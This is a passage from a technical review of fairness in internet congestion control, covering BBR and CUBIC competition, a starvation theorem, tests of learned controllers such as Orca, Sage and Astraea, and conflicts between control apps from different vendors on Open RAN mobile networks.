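| 6 | 38% | CUBIC dominated |

The two agree on the direction of the effect but not on how unequal the split becomes in a large buffer, where Tang's CUBIC connection eventually took the whole link. Tang also varied the travel time between runs, so the buffer may not explain all of the change. Turkovic and colleagues reported that loss-based controllers overpowered BBR in their testbed, but that isn't generally true in small buffers. A developer can't simply tune a controller to suit the buffer, because its size isn't available to senders.

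BBR connections can also be unfair to each other. *Fairness of Congestion-Based Congestion Control* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) reports tests on cloud servers in which connections with longer RTTs took bandwidth from connections with shorter ones, the opposite of Reno's bias. When one RTT was ten times the other, the connection with the shorter RTT could starve.

### Why BBR and CUBIC oscillate

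BBR and CUBIC sometimes take turns using a shared link, which models that assume a steady division of the link can't explain. In *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition*, Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025) traced the cause to the RTT check that BBR makes every ten seconds.

If CUBIC has a large window when BBR's RTT check begins, its packets stay in the queue even after BBR cuts its own traffic. BBR therefore overestimates the RTT, by 34% in one experiment. BBR's limit on packets in flight is proportional to this estimate, so it sends more for the next ten seconds, causing losses that shrink CUBIC's window. At the next check, CUBIC's window is small, so the queue empties and BBR measures the true RTT. BBR then lowers its limit, and CUBIC's window grows until it is large enough to distort another check.

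Scherrer and colleagues analysed how CUBIC's window size at one check determines its size at the next. Only one size stays the same from check to check. If, near that size, each extra packet at one check makes the next window more than one packet smaller, small deviations grow and the system never settles. The rule for unused capacity became unstable in the same way when its multiplier fell below −1.

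The proof covers one BBRv1 connection against one CUBIC connection. For links of up to 200 megabits per second, RTTs of up to 100 milliseconds and buffers of up to three BDPs, larger values of all three made oscillation more likely. Simulations closely matched the predicted boundary. Feedback delay played only a secondary role, even though BBR acts on an RTT estimate that may be ten seconds old.

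Oscillation also made the division less fair. In tests with ten connections and a buffer of 1.5 BDPs, BBR's excess share was largest when one to five of the connections used BBR, the same mixtures that oscillated. Averaging BBR's RTT estimates over several checks reduced the oscillation but would make BBR slower to detect a real route change. BBRv2 stopped the oscillation by tightening the limit on packets in flight, but in most tests it then got less than its fair share. BBRv3, which Google released in 2023, is also stable but takes more than its fair share.

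### The starvation theorem

Controllers can starve each other even when both run the same software. Arun and colleagues proved this for a large class of controllers that try to keep queues short, a group that includes BBR, Copa and PCC Vivace. The theorem applies to any controller that meets three conditions:

- It is deterministic, so the same starting state and the same delays always produce the same sending rates.
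- Alone on a steady link, it uses at least some fixed fraction of the capacity, which can be as little as 1%.
- Alone on a steady link, it settles into a range of RTTs, and neither the RTT nor the width of the range grows without limit on faster links.

Let δ be the largest width of that range. Real networks also have jitter, which is variation in delay from sources other than the bottleneck's queue, such as Wi-Fi equipment and the scheduling of tasks on a computer. If jitter can exceed 2δ, then for any ratio s, however large, some starting states and some pattern of jitter will give one of two connections at least s times the throughput of the other.

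Vegas needs precise delay measurements. If it tries to keep four packets in the queue, those packets take 0.5 milliseconds to drain at 96 megabits per second and 0.05 milliseconds at 960. A measurement error of 0.45 milliseconds can therefore change the sending rate tenfold, and jitter on Wi-Fi can reach tens of milliseconds.

The proof generalises this example. It considers a controller running alone on an endless series of links, each at least a thousand times as fast as the one before. The delays must all fall within a limited range, so two of the links must produce almost the same delays. The proof then puts two connections on a single link with the combined capacity of those two links, and chooses the jitter so that each connection measures exactly the delays it measured alone. Each controller therefore behaves as it did alone, so one keeps sending at its rate on the slower link and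 the other at its rate on the faster link.

To demonstrate the problem experimentally, Arun and colleagues ran pairs of connections over an emulated link of 120 megabits per second.

| Controller | Difference between the two connections | Throughputs, in megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Copa | One packet on one connection had an RTT of 59 milliseconds instead of 60 | 8.8 and 95 |
| BBR | RTTs of 40 and 80 milliseconds | 8.3 and 107 |
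| PCC Vivace | One connection received acknowledgements only every 60 milliseconds | 9.9 and 99.4 |
| PCC Allegro | One connection lost 2% of its packets at random | 10.3 and 99.1 |

The PCC controllers adjust their rates from experience, but Copa and BBR are hand-written. PCC Allegro responds to loss rather than delay, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It failed only when connections had unequal loss. One connection with 2% random loss filled the link when alone, and two connections with 2% loss each shared it fairly, so neither a solo test nor a test against an identical partner under identical conditions would have found the failure.

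The theorem proves that bad patterns exist, but not that they are common, and the experiments used an emulator. Arun and colleagues argue that the paths they emulated are common on the internet. The theorem excludes controllers that use randomness. BBR and PCC use some, but it did not protect them in these tests.

The theorem doesn't cover Reno and CUBIC because the queues they create keep swinging widely. In the test with delayed acknowledgements, one CUBIC connection got 3.2 times the throughput of the other, which is unfair but bounded. With either controller, a connection can still starve when only one connection suffers random losses.

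A controller may be able to limit unfairness by letting its delay swing by at least half the expected jitter, so that it keeps receiving new information. *Congestion control algorithms are not fair* (Arun, 2022) notes that a controller might also keep delay bounded without settling into a small range, though Arun knew of none that did. *FRCC* (Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, 2026) presented the first controller with a proven bound on unfairness under jitter. It uses delay to convey only the number of connections and estimates the link's capacity separately, so misreading the delay has a limited effect on the share it computes.

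The theorem applies regardless of who or what wrote the rule, so a frozen neural network that meets its conditions can cause starvation, just as a hand-written controller can.

### Would every sender switch to BBR?

Each company chooses its own controller, so if BBR takes bandwidth from CUBIC, a company using CUBIC can gain by switching. Mishra and colleagues concluded that this advantage shrinks as more companies switch. In the version of their model where all CUBIC connections slow down together, BBR connections as a group get a fixed share of the link, regardless of their number. With a buffer of three BDPs, that share is half.

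Suppose ten connections share 100 megabits per second, some using BBR and the rest CUBIC, and each group gets half. If two used BBR, they would get 25 each, which gives the others a reason to switch. With five in each group, every connection would get 10. If one connection then switched in either direction, it would be one of six sharing 50 and would get only 8.3. No connection gains by switching alone, so the even mixture is a Nash equilibrium.

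Tests with 50 connections found such mixtures, with more connections using CUBIC when buffers were larger. In tests with round-trip times of 10, 30 and 50 milliseconds, the connections with the shortest times were the ones better off staying with CUBIC. The slides for *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?* report that mixed equilibria also exist for BBRv2, with more CUBIC connections than for BBRv1.

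These results assume that companies care about throughput and that connections last long enough to reach a steady state. Neal Cardwell, one of BBR's developers, stressed the second assumption in a mailing-list reply to Taht (2022) about the paper, because web pages and many other transfers are short. Turkovic and colleagues found that some mixtures of controllers take up to 60 seconds to converge, longer than many connections last. In the model, BBR can also reach complete adoption where BBR's advantage never runs out. *Some of the Internet may be Heading Towards BBR Dominance* (Srivastava, Fund and Panwar, 2023) argues from experiments that parts of the internet may be going that way.

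Deployment figures show that BBR shares the internet with other congestion controllers, but not whether that mixture is an equilibrium or a stage in a transition. APNIC's *The game theory behind running CUBIC and BBR on the Internet* (2021) cites a measurement that found BBR on 22% of the 20,000 most popular websites. Mishra and colleagues cite an estimate from late 2019 that BBR carried more than 40% of downstream traffic, and Scherrer and colleagues were still using that estimate in 2025. Both figures are snapshots that predate BBRv3.

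### Which failures need no learning?

Hand-written controllers show persistent oscillation, starvation and dependence on conditions that the sender cannot see. They also show incompatible conventions and correlated responses, which might seem typical of trained software. BBR and CUBIC have incompatible conventions because they treat the same full buffer differently. BBR connections respond in a correlated way because they tend to synchronise their ten-second checks and cut their traffic together. Hand-written controllers can't show mutual adaptation, because their rules stay fixed.

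An experiment that runs a learned controller against CUBIC also needs a run in which a hand-written controller replaces the learned one, with the same buffer and RTTs. If the learned controller takes three quarters of a link with a buffer of 1.5 BDPs, BBRv1 would take about the same share there, so the result is not evidence against learning.

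## Do learned congestion controllers share a link fairly?

Learned congestion controllers can share a link fairly with copies of themselves, mostly when conditions resemble their training. Outside the training range, or when competing with CUBIC, they often take almost all of the link or almost none of it. Much of the evidence comes from Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) at the University of Sussex, whose *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* reports a 404-hour experiment on emulated links covering 6,270 connections. They tested Orca, Sage, Astraea and PCC Vivace alongside CUBIC and BBRv3. They left out Aurora because it had performed poorly in their earlier tests, particularly when several connections competed.

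### What each controller learns from

Jay and colleagues trained Aurora as the only sender on simulated links that carried 100 to 500 packets per second, or about 1.2 to 6 megabits per second. In their tests, it still used nearly the full capacity of a 128-megabit-per-second link, but again with no other sender present.

Orca runs a neural network on top of CUBIC. CUBIC adjusts the congestion window after every acknowledgement, and the neural network adjusts it again at regular intervals, 20 milliseconds by default. The neural network's adjustments depend heavily on the lowest round-trip time and the highest delivery rate measured on the connection so far. Its reward is based on "power", roughly throughput divided by delay, and has no term for other connections' shares of the link. Orca's designers expected fairness to come from this reward together with CUBIC's multiplicative decrease after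 a loss.

Sage learned without sending a single packet during training. Yen, Abbasloo and Chao (2023), in *Computers Can Learn from the Heuristic Designs and Master Internet Congestion Control*, ran 13 hand-written controllers, including CUBIC, Vegas and BBRv2, on more than 1,000 emulated networks. They recorded over 60 million data points on what each controller could observe, how it changed its window and what reward followed. A neural network then learned from the recordings which actions tend to lead to high rewards. Its inputs are 69 statistics, many of them computed over short, medium and long periods, and its output is the ratio of the next window to the current one. For a controller running alone, the reward was a version of power. For a controller sharing a link with CUBIC, it was

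e^(−8(x − 1)²),

where x is the controller's rate divided by its fair share. A controller with exactly its fair share scores 1. With half its share, or one and a half times its share, it scores 0.14, and with nothing or double it scores almost zero.

Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, trained Astraea with two to five connections on the link at once, all running the same policy. Each copy sees only its own connection's statistics, such as throughput relative to the highest so far and delay relative to the lowest so far. It raises or lowers its window by a percentage, as Aurora does with its rate. The reward increases with the link's total throughput and decreases with delay, loss, differences between the connections' throughputs and fluctuations in each connection's throughput.

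Vivace has no training phase and no neural network. In *PCC Vivace*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2018) defined its utility score as

x^0.9 − 900 × x × (growth in delay) − 11.35 × x × loss,

where x is the sending rate in megabits per second and the growth in delay is in seconds per second. A sender at 50 megabits tries 52.5 and 47.5 for one round trip each. If the link has room, the scores are 35.3 and 32.3, a slope of about 0.6 points per megabit, so the sender speeds up by about 0.6 megabits. Further steps in the same direction get larger. If the queue is growing, the delay term takes over. At 50 megabits, a round-trip time that rises by 20 milliseconds every second costs 900 points, far more than the 34 points that the throughput is worth.

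| Controller | Other senders during training | Sharing in the reward | Learns after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | None | No | No |
| Orca | None | No | No, the Sussex tests used a fixed model |
| Sage | One CUBIC connection in some recordings | Yes, with CUBIC | No |
| Astraea | One to four copies of itself | Yes, with copies | No |
| Vivace | No training phase | No | Yes, continuously |

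### What Aurora's solo training left out

Liao and colleagues ran several Aurora connections on an 80 Mbps link with a large buffer, and one connection kept all the bandwidth. Aurora had trained alone, so its training had not penalized this. The test link was also more than ten times as fast as any it had trained on.

Training Aurora against TCP might not help. Jay and colleagues warn that an agent trained this way might learn to "occasionally cause packet loss just to force TCP into backing off". They did not observe this, but a rough calculation shows that Aurora's reward would favor it. Suppose Aurora and CUBIC each send 150 packets per second on a link that carries 300. Aurora sends a burst that overflows the buffer, and both lose packets. Aurora briefly loses 100 points for a 5% loss rate and another 100 for an extra tenth of a second of delay. CUBIC then cuts its window by 30%, which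 frees about 45 packets per second. Aurora can use that capacity to gain up to 450 points in every interval until CUBIC recovers.

### Copies of one controller

The main Sussex tests put two connections on a link of 100 megabits per second. One ran for 2,000 round trips, and the other joined a quarter of the way through. Mazilu and colleagues compared the two connections' goodput, the rate at which useful data arrives, over the last 500 round trips. They varied the round-trip time from 20 to 200 milliseconds, used buffers of 0.2, 1 and 4 bandwidth-delay products (BDPs), and ran every test five times.

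Orca was the least fair of the learned controllers when both connections had the same round-trip time. With a buffer of 1 BDP, one Orca connection always got more than twice the goodput of the other. Jain's index can still be close to 0.9 for such a split. Orca did better with the other two buffer sizes but was still usually less fair than CUBIC, which suggests that Orca does not inherit CUBIC's fairness. Liao and colleagues suggest that Orca's neural network suppresses the reaction to loss that evens out the shares in hand-written TCP.

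Two Sage connections shared the link well at most settings but were slow to reach equal shares, taking 110 seconds in one run with a round-trip time of 80 milliseconds. Their fairness became erratic with the buffer of 0.2 BDPs, which is smaller than any in Sage's recordings. Sage never trained with a copy of itself, but Yen and colleagues argue that a policy that can compete fairly with CUBIC has already learned the harder task.

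Astraea's connections divided the link almost equally at round-trip times up to 140 milliseconds, the longest in its training, and less equally from 160 to 200. Fairness was also high at bandwidths inside the training range and lower outside it. In a test with four connections and a round-trip time of 200 milliseconds, Astraea quickly settled into a stable but very unequal split, in which the first connection held back all the later ones.

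The hand-written controllers did not always share the link fairly either. With a buffer of 4 BDPs, CUBIC connections converged so slowly that their shares were often still unequal at the end, and BBRv3 was substantially unfair because the new connection sometimes stopped its initial speed-up too early.

Dong and colleagues proved that any number of Vivace senders on one link converge to equal rates if they all use the same utility score. In line with this theorem, Vivace connections with equal round-trip times shared fairly on most links. But when Mazilu and colleagues gave one connection a round-trip time of 20 milliseconds and the other a longer one, the connection with the shorter time dominated at every buffer size. Vivace measures each trial rate for one round trip, so a 20-millisecond connection can take ten steps in the time a 200-millisecond connection takes one. It isn't clear whether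 the theorem was meant to cover connections with unequal round-trip times.

Orca was also very unfair between connections with different round-trip times, except with the smallest buffer. Sage, whose recordings contained no such connections, was less fair than CUBIC when the longer round-trip time exceeded 100 milliseconds. Astraea was the fairest of all the controllers, including the hand-written ones, and kept shares close to equal even when one connection was outside its training range. It acts at fixed time intervals, and its reward compares throughputs; neither depends on round-trip time. BBRv3 let the connection with the longer round-trip time starve the other when the buffer was 1 BDP.

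Mazilu and colleagues also tested three bottlenecks in a row, with one long connection crossing all three and a short connection on each. Proportional fairness would give the long connection 25 megabits per second and each short one 75. CUBIC and BBRv3 came close to this split, as did Astraea within its training range. Vivace's long connection got much less. Sage's split was closer to equal, and at short round-trip times its long connection got more than the short ones. None of the learned controllers had been trained on paths with several bottlenecks, so their splits are side effects of training on other networks.

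Copies can also affect one another in ways that a fairness score misses. Dong and colleagues designed Vivace to keep its rate up when a link randomly drops up to 5% of packets, which is useful on a poor wireless connection. They proved that this tolerance has a price when many senders share a link. In a simplified version that ignores delay, n senders that each tolerate a random loss rate of p will together cause a loss rate of

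(np − 1) / (n − 1)

once n is above 1/p. With a tolerance of 5%, up to 20 senders cause no loss, 40 cause 2.6% and 100 cause 4%. In an emulated test, the version of Vivace that ignores delay did approach 5% loss as the number of connections grew, and BBR reached 14%.

### Training several senders together

Astraea is the clearest attempt to make fairness part of training. During training, a second neural network estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Its inputs describe the whole link, including the number of connections, their highest and lowest throughputs, and the link's capacity. The policy learns from these estimates but never receives the link-wide information, so each copy can run without it after deployment.

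Liao and colleagues chose not to use Jain's index in the reward because it changes too little when throughputs are nearly equal. On a link of 100 megabits, a split of 60 and 40 scores 0.96 and a split of 55 and 45 scores 0.99, so a policy would gain little reward by narrowing the gap further. Astraea instead penalizes the standard deviation of the throughputs, which halves when the gap halves.

The resulting policy tolerates more delay when its own throughput is low. All connections on a link share a queue, so at a given delay a slower connection is still speeding up while a faster one is already slowing down. Capacity shifts from the faster connection to the slower one until they are equal. The policy learned this rule in training, but it resembles the signals that hand-written controllers use to communicate their fair share.

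In the tests by Liao and colleagues, Astraea's connections had an average Jain's index of 0.991. A connection came within 10% of its fair share 0.4 seconds after another joined or left, compared with 1.5 seconds for Orca and 3.4 for Vivace. Its throughput then varied about a third as much as Vivace's. The index stayed above 0.95 on links of 20 to 200 megabits per second with round-trip times of 30 to 200 milliseconds. It stayed high with up to 1,000 connections, though training never included more than five.

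The Sussex results support the claim that Astraea is fair within its training range but contradict the claim for 200 milliseconds. Mazilu and colleagues found a possible reason in Astraea's released code, which configures the emulated links to use fair queueing. Under fair queueing, the link queues each connection separately and serves them in turn, so even a greedy controller can look fair. The researchers could not be certain that the published tests used this setting. If the tests did use it, part of Astraea's measured fairness came from the link and not from the policy.

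A later design called Jury is intended to work across a wider range of network conditions by withholding throughput from its neural network, which receives only relative changes in delay and loss. According to Mazilu and colleagues, Jury worked far outside its training conditions in its published evaluation, but they could not test it because its code was not available.

Joint training also does not solve the problem of independent developers. Every connection in Astraea's training ran the same policy and earned a shared reward, so Astraea learned to cooperate with copies of itself. Liao and colleagues chose not to let deployed copies keep learning, because each machine might then develop its own policy and cause unpredictable unfairness. Another company's software would differ from Astraea at least as much as those copies would.

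### Learned controllers against CUBIC

Mazilu and colleagues next ran one connection of each kind against one CUBIC connection. They call a controller friendly if it uses no more bandwidth than CUBIC, so a controller that leaves the whole link to CUBIC counts as friendly.

| Controller | Buffer of 0.2 BDPs | Buffer of 1 BDP | Buffer of 4 BDPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Took nearly everything | Depended on which started first | Usually got less than CUBIC |
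| Sage | Usually took more, but varied greatly between runs | Gave up most of the link | Gave up most of the link |
| Astraea | Fairly equal at most round-trip times | Gave up nearly everything above 140 milliseconds | Gave up nearly everything above 60 milliseconds |
| Vivace | Got much less than CUBIC | Got much less than CUBIC | Got much less than CUBIC |
| BBRv3 | Took most of the link | Took most of the link | Closer to equal at long round-trip times |

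With the smallest buffer, Orca took more bandwidth than CUBIC by continuing to send despite packet losses. BBRv3 also took more than CUBIC, so this test alone does not show that learning made sharing less fair. The two differed much more in a test with more connections. When several CUBIC connections joined a link with a 30-millisecond round-trip time and the smallest buffer, BBRv3 got two to three times as much bandwidth as the average CUBIC connection, while Orca got nearly 100 times as much.

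How Orca shares a link with CUBIC depends on which starts first, because Orca relies on its early measurements. With a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds and a buffer of 1 BDP, an Orca connection that started first dominated CUBIC. It had measured the empty link, so its estimates of the round-trip time and capacity were accurate, and it yielded little bandwidth when CUBIC arrived. When CUBIC started first, Orca's lowest measured delay included time in the queue and its highest measured rate was low, so Orca sent less aggressively and the two converged to fair shares. With a buffer of 4 BDPs, an Orca connection that started second got no bandwidth at all, and one that started first repeatedly moved towards equal shares and away again. Orca's policy was frozen throughout, so these differences did not come from further training. Testing only one starting order would have led to the wrong conclusion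 about the other.

Astraea and Vivace give way to CUBIC, as Vegas did to Reno, because they slow down when delay rises. In a very small buffer, even a full queue adds hardly any delay, and there Astraea did not give way to a single CUBIC connection. Against several, at a round-trip time of 30 milliseconds, it took at least ten times as much bandwidth as each of them. Vivace gets closer to a fair share as the number of CUBIC connections grows, according to Dong and colleagues. With many CUBIC connections, the queue is almost always full, so delay stops changing and Vivace responds only to loss.

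Sage's behaviour is harder to explain, because its reward penalises giving up its share of the link as heavily as taking double that share. With buffers of 1 and 4 BDPs, it eventually gave up almost all of the link, even after capturing most of it at the start. Mazilu and colleagues point to the delay-sensitive controllers in its training recordings as a possible explanation. They also reproduced the one two-connection test in which Yen and colleagues showed Sage sharing fairly with CUBIC, so the original result was correct but didn't extend to other settings.

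Sage became more aggressive as more CUBIC connections shared the link. With the smallest buffer, it got between 1 and 100 times as much bandwidth as the average CUBIC connection. Mazilu and colleagues conjecture that Sage learned to respond to competition by becoming more aggressive because it trained only on links with two connections.

The training method evidently matters as much as the reward. Yen and colleagues found that a sharing reward wasn't enough on its own when they retrained Orca for seven days with Sage's two rewards and on Sage's networks. They counted a controller as a winner on a network if its score was within 10% of the best. After retraining, Orca's winning rate among learned controllers fell from 34% to 7% when it ran alone, and from 18% to 13% when it shared a link with CUBIC. A controller that used Sage's inputs and rewards but learned by trial and error won half of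 the tests with CUBIC and only 4% of those without.

### When the link changes

Training ranges also matter when link conditions change during a connection. Mazilu and colleagues ran single connections on a link whose bandwidth and round-trip time changed every ten seconds, within ranges of 1 to 100 megabits per second and 20 to 200 milliseconds. CUBIC used the available capacity best, Astraea used less than half of it, and Sage did worst.

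The learned controllers compare current delay with the lowest delay they have measured, and none was trained on links where the underlying round-trip time changed. If the route gets longer, delay rises and stays high, and the controllers treat the increase as congestion. Traffic from other senders also raises delay, so a policy that can't distinguish it from a longer route may give up bandwidth when no other sender is there to use it.

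Random loss had the opposite effect. When the loss rate varied between 0 and 5% and the round-trip time stayed fixed, the learned controllers coped well, while CUBIC and BBRv3 slowed down badly. Developers who test mainly for resistance to loss would see learned controllers at their best.

*An experimental study of the learnability of congestion control* (Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues, 2014) found that controllers designed by a computer program for an assumed network tolerated wrong assumptions about link speed but needed precise ones about the number of senders. Astraea's results with 1,000 connections suggest that training with several senders can reduce sensitivity to the number of senders, at least when all the senders run copies of the same controller.

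### Making Aurora fairer after the fact

Retraining an existing controller with small changes would take less work than designing a new one. *Fair-Aurora* (Mbrice and Liu, 2026), a student course report, rebuilt Aurora in a simple simulator and tried three changes. One added a penalty for throughput above an estimated fair share, another gave the policy two extra inputs (the estimated number of competitors and its own share of the capacity), and the third raised the weight on loss from its original 2,000. Each modified version then shared a link with an unmodified Aurora over 50 runs, with one controller starting 50 steps before the other.

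| Modified version | Average Jain's index | Its throughput, in megabits per second | Unmodified Aurora's throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (two unmodified copies) | 0.90 | Not given | Not given |
| Fair-share penalty of 0.5 | 0.81 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Fair-share penalty of 2 | 0.88 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Fair-share penalty of 5 | 0.64 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Two extra inputs | 0.86 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Loss weight of 8,000 | 0.87 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
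| Loss weight of 16,000 | 0.83 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

No modified version beat the two unmodified copies. The index varied by about 0.1 from run to run, too much to rank the top few rows, and Mbrice and Liu trained each version only once. The drop at a penalty of 5 is much larger than that variation. The controller penalized most heavily for taking too much bandwidth still took the most. Mbrice and Liu suggest that it learned to speed up while it was alone, when the penalty didn't apply, and then kept its share.

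The unmodified copies shared the link far better here than in the test by Liao and colleagues, where one Aurora connection took all the bandwidth. Mbrice and Liu suspect that their training included more random loss, which made the policy more cautious. But Jay and colleagues trained with the same range of random loss, 0 to 5%. Link speed may be a better explanation, since the simulated links were within Aurora's training range and the 80-megabit link used by Liao and colleagues was far outside it.

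Against CUBIC, the unmodified Aurora got 9.5 times as much throughput. The higher loss weight reduced this to 5.2 times, but the fair-share penalty increased it to 13 times, so a change meant to help one kind of partner hurt another. Mbrice and Liu also measured harm, the fraction of CUBIC's solo throughput that it loses when Aurora joins. Harm averaged 24% with the unmodified version and 12% with the higher loss weight. These losses are small given how unequal the shares were, which suggests that CUBIC used little of the simulated link even when alone, probably because of random packet loss. Much of Aurora's extra throughput may therefore have come from capacity that CUBIC would have left idle anyway.

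### Different learned controllers on one link

If several companies deployed their own learned controllers, those controllers would regularly share links with each other. The main studies barely cover this case. Mazilu and colleagues paired each controller with a copy of itself or with CUBIC. Yen and colleagues ranked 14 learned designs in a "league", but the scores came from running each design alone or against CUBIC, not against each other.

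*Fair-Aurora* is a limited exception because it pairs policies that differ in one detail of their training. In several cases, that small difference led one policy to take more than twice the other's share of the link, and which policy took more depended on the training change. Controllers from different developers would differ in inputs, reward, training data and timing all at once.

Dong and colleagues offer another partial case, with two Vivace connections that had different utility scores. They first analysed senders that ignore delay and maximise

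x − c × x × loss / (1 − loss),

where each sender has its own penalty c. They proved that the senders converge to any chosen division of the link if each one's c equals the capacity divided by its intended rate. To split 100 megabits into 80 and 20, the penalties would be 1.25 and 5. In an emulated test, they changed two connections' utility scores three times, and the actual rates closely followed the planned ones.

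One designer chose both scores in that test, but separate owners could each pick the penalty that suits them. If both chose 1.25 in the hope of getting 80 megabits, the same formula gives an equilibrium in which each sends 60 and the link drops one packet in six, leaving them with 50 each. If one then raised its penalty to 2, the value for an equal split, its throughput would fall to about 36, so neither owner would want to raise its penalty first. The choice isn't purely theoretical, because the commercial system that Cohen and colleagues described adjusts this kind of setting for each customer's service, although their goal was better service and not a larger share.

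### Which of these controllers carry real traffic?

Orca, Sage and Astraea are research prototypes. Mazilu and colleagues describe learned congestion control as being in its early days, and Yen and colleagues say that Sage needs to use less computing power before it is practical. Vivace, which has no neural network, is the only one of the five with a known large commercial deployment. Compira Labs has for years run a commercial system based on a modified version of Vivace, which none of these fairness tests covered. The source code of WebRTC, a library for calls in web browsers, also contains a version of Vivace, though that doesn't show that anyone has switched it on.

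## What happens when control apps from different vendors run one mobile network?

Control apps that each work well alone can undo one another's settings when they run on the same mobile network, and some of these clashes are hard to foresee. The operator is well placed to notice and stop a clash because it chooses the apps and runs the equipment that carries all their commands. On the internet, by contrast, nobody approves a sender's controller before it joins a link.

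### How Open RAN works

The radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that connects phones by radio, mainly base stations and the software that runs them. *Open RAN xApps Design and Evaluation* (Hoffmann, Janji and colleagues, 2023) explains that one vendor traditionally supplied most of it as a sealed product. Open RAN divides that product into modules with standard connections, so an operator can replace one function and keep the rest. It also adds two controllers, one that runs fast apps called xApps and one that runs slower apps called rApps. Both kinds read measurements from base stations and send back settings.

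A typical app divides a cell's spectrum, in small units called resource blocks, among "slices", which are groups of users with similar needs, such as people watching video or sensors sending short readings. Researchers train many of these apps by reinforcement learning. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh, 2025) says that O-RAN specifications require developers to train and validate a model offline before it enters the app catalogue, and that operators can't modify it afterwards, so the policy stays fixed. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) cites a report that more than 50 companies are developing control apps (xApps and rApps).

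### Three kinds of conflict

The O-RAN Alliance distinguishes direct, indirect and implicit conflicts.

In a *direct* conflict, two apps control the same setting. One app might raise a base station's transmit power to keep distant users connected, while another lowers it to reduce interference with neighbouring cells.

In an *indirect* conflict, the apps control different settings that affect the same outcome. *Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) gives the example of one app that changes how strongly phones prefer a cell and another that tilts the cell's antenna. Both changes move the boundary where phones switch to the next cell.

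In an *implicit* conflict, the apps pursue different outcomes through different settings, and how they affect each other is not obvious. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that adjusts a cell's bandwidth to use spectrum more efficiently. This changes the number of resource blocks that a second app can divide among slices.

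An operator can find direct conflicts by comparing lists of the settings that each app controls. Finding indirect and implicit conflicts requires knowledge of how the network behaves. Brach del Prever and colleagues call a conflict indirect if someone can observe the dependence between the settings, and implicit if not, so an implicit conflict becomes indirect once engineers work out the connection.

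### The PACIFISTA experiments

Brach del Prever and colleagues tested their apps on Colosseum, an emulator in which real radios exchange signals while a computer simulates how they fade and reflect in a particular place. The scenario reproduced part of Rome, with one base station and six users within 50 metres of it. The base station had 50 resource blocks to divide among three slices. One slice carried heavy data traffic at 4 megabits per second. The other two carried light traffic, and one of them was sensitive to delay.

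Five of the eight apps did not learn. Every 250 milliseconds, each divided the blocks at random around its own fixed averages, so some apps consistently gave the heavy-data slice many blocks and others gave it few. The other three were neural networks trained with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning method. All three were trained for the same combined goal of high throughput for the heavy-data slice, many delivered packets for the sensor slice and short queues for the delay-sensitive slice. One set how many blocks each slice received, another set the rule for serving users within a slice, and the third set both.

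A throughput app and an energy-saving app both missed their goals when they ran together. Alone, the throughput app delivered a median of about 4 megabits per second, and the energy-saving app used about 5 of the 50 blocks. With both running, the number of blocks swung back and forth. Throughput was about 50% lower than with the throughput app alone, and the network used more blocks than with the energy-saving app alone.

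The swings in this example occurred because the two apps kept sending contradictory commands and the base station followed whichever had arrived last. Both apps were scripted and neither reacted to the state of the network, so the cause differs from that of the swings produced by several senders all correcting the same gap. Trained apps could cause the same problem, so the example is evidence about opposed goals rather than about learning.

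Another comparison used the scripted app that gave the heavy-data slice plenty of blocks as its baseline. When an app with similar averages ran alongside it, the slice received 8.6% fewer blocks and its throughput fell by 16.4%. With an app whose averages were very different, the slice received 26% fewer blocks and its throughput fell by 31.8%. The same pair of apps caused a loss of about 50% in the earlier example, so the size of the loss seems to depend on details of the test, and neither figure is a good guide to what another network would lose.

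A conflict that hurt one slice could also help another. In the pairing where the heavy-data slice lost 16.4%, the delay-sensitive slice received 51% more blocks and its queue shrank by 84%. An operator therefore has to decide which slice's performance matters before calling a conflict harmful.

The trained apps showed little conflict. Brach del Prever and colleagues found that the two apps that divided blocks among slices behaved much alike, which they attribute to the shared goal. But researchers had designed all three apps for the same goal and the same three slices, so we can infer little about apps from rival vendors.

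### A clash between trained apps with the same goal

Cinemre and colleagues provide clearer evidence about training, in a case where two apps clashed despite sharing a goal. In their simulated network of four radio units and 16 users, one app set the transmit power on each group of resource blocks, and the other assigned the groups to users. Each app trained separately for 100,000 episodes, with a reward for the total data delivered. During training, the resource that the other app would later control was always divided equally.

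Like the players in the lever game, the two apps had the same goal, but performance dropped in every scenario when they ran together. The loss was 5% with light traffic and slow-moving users, and 16% with heavy traffic and fast-moving ones. Cinemre and colleagues suggest that the power app sometimes assigned power to blocks that no user was using, or gave little power to a user who had received many blocks. Each app had learned to work with an equal division of the resource the other controlled, but the other app divided it unequally.

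### Predicting a clash before deployment

Brach del Prever and colleagues built a tool, also called PACIFISTA, to find conflicts before an operator installs an app. Each new app first runs in a sandbox, a test environment such as an emulator, under several sets of conditions that differ in the number of users, their movements and their traffic. The tool records the settings the app chooses and the resulting performance, then builds a profile of how often each value occurred. In one check, the difference between a profile built from 3,000 samples and one built from more than 60,000 was less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

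The tool then draws graphs that connect apps to the settings they control, and settings to the performance measures they affect. If two apps connect to the same setting, they have a direct conflict. If they control different settings that connect to the same performance measure, they have an indirect or implicit conflict. Settings can also connect to each other. For example, when an rApp switches off a base station, the station's transmit power drops to zero, whatever value an xApp has chosen.

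A graph can show a possible conflict but not its severity, so the tool also compares profiles. Suppose one app always gives a slice 10 blocks, a second always gives it 12, and a third always 40. A standard statistical measure, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, equals 1 for every pair because no two apps make the same choice. The area between the distributions is small for 10 and 12 but large for 10 and 40, so it is a better measure of severity.

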